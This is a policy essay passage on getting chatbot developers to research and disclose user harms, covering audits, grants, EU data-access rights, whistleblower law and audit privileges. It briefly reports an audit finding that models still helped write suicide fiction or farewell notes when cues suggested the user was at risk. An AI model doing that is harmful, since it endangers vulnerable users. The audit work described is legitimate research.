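OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). This protected users' privacy, but it meant Transluce had to trust that the companies' scans picked up what mattered.

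Transluce used its special access to find that, apart from banners pointing to crisis services, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces. It also found that recent models still helped with fiction about suicide, or with farewell notes, when details suggested that the user was the one at risk. OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports were useful.

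Transluce tested models from eight developers, including several that had not supplied any data. A developer therefore could not avoid the comparison by refusing to cooperate, which removes much of the comparison penalty. This would be hard to replicate in a study of real users, because a developer could refuse to let its users be studied.

Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it had signed with the companies, so readers can see what the companies were allowed to control. Other evaluators have accepted tight restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who test models before release. These contracts require OpenAI's written approval before any publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and never makes payment depend on the result.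 It has approved several reports, but a company could also use a clause like this to block an accurate but embarrassing report, and the public would not know the report existed.

An evaluator can refuse such terms if it can afford to lose the work. The research nonprofit FAR.AI writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

### Grants from the companies

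In September 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million for independent research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) covers studies of friendships, emotional development and the effects of time spent with AI. Developers have published least on these subjects. Anthropic announced a programme of the same size for research on wellbeing. The table compares the two programmes, and some of Anthropic's terms come from Vota's *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (2026).

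| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | Research on teenagers' use of AI and its effects on them | Tests of how models treat users |
| Size of a grant | Up to $1 million | Typically $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| Must grantees publish? | No, but OpenAI strongly encourages it | Yes, as open-source projects |
| Can the company block findings? | The announcement mentions no veto, but grantees must accept any further terms in a grant agreement | No veto or embargo |

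Anthropic has the better publication terms, but it is paying for model tests, which are unlikely to show whether anyone became lonelier. OpenAI is willing to pay for studies that could show this, but a grantee who finds harm is only required to tell OpenAI. Funding the studies OpenAI wants under Anthropic's publication terms would cost neither company extra money.

A panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisers chooses the projects. Its criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies, and how well it complements OpenAI's internal research. Both criteria are reasonable, but a study can complement a company's research without addressing the question the company would rather avoid. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that grantees will have only about four months before OpenAI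 wants an update, hardly enough time to get ethical approval and recruit teenagers. However, the update is only a progress report, and projects can run for longer.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) objected more broadly to an earlier OpenAI programme that offered $2 million for research on mental health. Its grants were worth $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. They argued that small studies produce inconclusive results, which make the science look more uncertain than it needs to be. Accepting the money can also harm the research directly, as Matias and Epps found in their own projects when grieving families refused to talk to scientists funded by the companies they blamed.

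The new grants for research on teenagers are large enough to resolve the complaint about grant size, but not the complaint that OpenAI is withholding what researchers need most, its records of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI announced no usage data to go with the grants, so grantees may have to rely on what teenagers remember about their own use.

Companies can fund research without choosing it. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments, with initial money from their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. This would spread the cost, but an association run by the developers is a questionable choice for protecting the assessments' independence.

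The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better precedent. Since 1980 it has received roughly half of its core funding from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from carmakers, and neither chooses its studies. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two influential studies linking air pollution to early death and demanded the data, which contained confidential information about participants. The institute obtained the data, had a new team reanalyse them and in 2000 largely confirmed the results. Its balanced funding helped make this finding credible to both sides. A similar body for chatbots could fund multi-year studies, but it would still need access to the companies' data.

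### Data by right

In the European Union, some researchers no longer need a company's permission to obtain its data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets them demand data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to mental health and risks to minors (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026).

A researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. It then sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator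 decides whether to accept the changes.

The detailed rules list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request, so researchers might obtain an adverse finding that a company had not disclosed. Companies must also publish an overview of the data they hold. As in Dye's model, a company's silence is more suspicious when outsiders know it has data.

So far, the right of access has produced little evidence to assess. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. Almost seven months later, regulators were still meeting the companies to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Plenty of researchers are interested, and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, reports that 116 took part in a survey about their needs before applications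 opened. The regulator also tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough. This is a real hurdle for those studying posts on X, but hardly affects research on private conversations with a chatbot.

When Matias and Epps wrote in December 2025, European officials had not decided whether these rules would apply to OpenAI. The rules now cover ChatGPT because it has been designated as a search engine, but that designation would also give OpenAI an argument for refusing a request for data on people who confide in ChatGPT. Claude and the companion apps have no such designation, so researchers can't use Article 40 to get data from them.

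The right also covers only existing data, so it cannot make a company survey its users or run an experiment. A company that expects to hand over its survey results has one more reason not to run the survey, though it would find it harder to avoid having conversation logs.

### Logs that users hand over

Users can give researchers their own chat histories without a company's approval. For companion apps that neither publish research nor fall under the European rules, donated chat histories may be the only evidence of what real users experience.

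The selection bias can be large. If 1% of users have had a harmful experience and they are 20 times as likely as others to donate their logs, they will make up about 17% of donors. Collecting more donations through the same channels won't reduce this bias.

Researchers could reduce the bias by inviting a random sample of the public instead of waiting for volunteers. They could ask everyone in the sample about their mood and chatbot use, including those who refuse to donate, and check how donors differ from the rest. Following the same people for a year would help show whether changes in chatbot use come before changes in mood. Some people would still refuse because of what is in their logs, and a random sample would include few people with rare problems such as delusions.

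### Protecting those who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses the next year. It soon accepted that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports instead. It removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. A pilot who reports within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for an unintended violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

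NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will admit to mistakes under the right terms. It is harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how common a mistake is.

A neutral body could collect adverse findings from AI developers in the same way and publish them without names. In principle, this would remove the comparison penalty. But there are only a handful of large chatbot developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so readers would know at once which company had studied a chatbot with a billion weekly users. Parents also couldn't use anonymous findings to decide which chatbot to allow. And unlike pilots, who have a personal reason to make flying safer, a developer's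 managers don't share the risk that their most dependent users face.

Environmental law offers a closer comparison because it protects companies, not just individuals. Under a 1995 EPA policy, a company that finds a violation in its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it can escape most of the penalty. The EPA can still reclaim any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. More than twenty states passed their own laws. Some gave immunity from penalties, and some made the audit privileged, so the company could withhold it from regulators and from people suing it.

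In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. They later found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance, though those that volunteered may have been about to improve anyway.

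Immunity therefore seems to encourage reporting, but mainly as a complement to enforcement. A company with immunity avoids the fine by telling the regulator what it found, while a company with a privilege can keep its findings secret. The case for secrecy is weaker, since a survey that the National Conference of State Legislatures published in 1998 found little sign that the state laws had led companies to audit more.

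The reports may also cover mostly minor problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies using the EPA's self-audit policy mostly disclosed minor violations, such as missing paperwork. Chatbot developers with a similar policy might report late crisis referrals but not their products' effects on users' loneliness.

### What a privilege would hide

Opponents argue that audit privileges protect companies by keeping evidence from the people those companies have hurt. A family whose son died after months of conversations with a chatbot might need the developer's study to prove that the company knew of the danger. If the study is privileged, the family could lose a case it deserved to win. Courts have already had trouble with this problem under ordinary attorney–client privilege, as in Meta's disputes over legal advice on its research.

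One reply is that the law can protect the analysis without protecting the underlying facts. In American civil cases, lawyers can use the facts that the National Transportation Safety Board collects about a crash, but not its report on the probable cause. A 2005 federal law similarly lets hospitals analyse a medical error in confidence with an approved safety organisation, while the patient's medical records remain available to the patient's lawyers.

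This distinction works well when the facts exist before the analysis, as they do in a crashed plane's flight recorder or a patient's chart. In research on users, the important fact is often the result of the analysis. No one can tell from logs alone that heavy users became lonelier; someone has to run a survey and compare the groups. A company could classify that comparison as analysis and keep it secret.

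A workable rule would have to leave the data, methods and statistical results open to disclosure, but protect staff discussions of what the results might mean, whose decision caused the problem and what to do about it. Families could still prove what the company had found, and researchers could speculate in writing without worrying that a lawyer would read one sentence aloud to a jury. The rule would not protect a company from the finding itself, so it would do little for managers who mainly fear bad publicity.

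Most of the proposals for AI would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a standard. The RISE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some claims over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided that the developers publish certain information about their models. The shield would not apply when someone confides in a chatbot at home. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have given developers a defence against some personal injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Either approach could make studies of users a condition of protection, but either could also give a developer immunity for doing an undemanding test.

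Outside researchers need protection too. Developers' terms of service can allow them to suspend an account for the kind of conversation a safety test requires, such as one in which the researcher pretends to be suicidal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their products in good faith. Such a promise places little burden on developers and requires no privilege, but it helps only with testing a product's replies.

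### Protecting the employee who tells

Michael Wagner concluded from the election project that researchers inside the companies should have legal protection so that they can be more open with outsiders. In the United States, any protection they have depends heavily on what they report and to whom.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and only if they report either a violation of the law itself or a danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.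 The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as help with making biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that worsened a thousand people's delusions over a year would not qualify, because those are a thousand separate incidents.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator or Congress. An employee fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and the company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights.

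Evidence that a chatbot was encouraging suicide would probably count as a danger to public health. A study linking heavy use with loneliness might not, since a company could argue that a correlation does not show a substantial or specific danger. An employee would have to guess how a court would see the study before risking their career to report it.

Older laws fill some of the gap. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Federal law protects those who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can also pay them part of any large penalty. Frances Haugen's lawyers used that route in 2021. These laws help if a company has lied to customers or investors about its research. They offer little to an employee whose company has only withheld an adverse study, because that is usually legal. A legal duty to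 report such findings would extend whistleblower protection to these employees, because withholding a study would then be a violation.

### Why more leaks can mean less research

Whistleblower protection makes hidden findings more likely to come out. If nothing else changes, it also makes research less attractive to managers. In the earlier worked example, the company ran the study only when the chance of a leak was below about 0.2. Meta continued its research after the 2021 leak but reorganised its most sensitive teams, which made it easier to control who saw their work.

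Employees can only report what the company has found out. If a law made leaking completely safe, they could end up with no findings to leak, especially about slow harms such as emotional reliance, which nobody notices without a study.

It matters where the report goes. In the example, a leak to the public cost the company $60 million. Suppose instead that an employee takes the finding to a regulator, which keeps it confidential but imposes costs of $20 million. Even if the chance of this is 0.5, studying and concealing has a payoff of −0.2, compared with −0.9 for not studying:

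−1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 0.5 × 20) = −0.2

The company therefore runs the study. If the same chance had applied to a public leak, the payoff would have been −6.2. So a confidential channel can give employees a safe way to report without deterring the company from doing research, as long as most of them use it instead of going to the press. They are more likely to use it if the regulator acts on their reports. In the United States, however, no federal agency has clear responsibility for a chatbot's effects on its users' moods. Parents and doctors would also still learn nothing unless the regulator published its findings.
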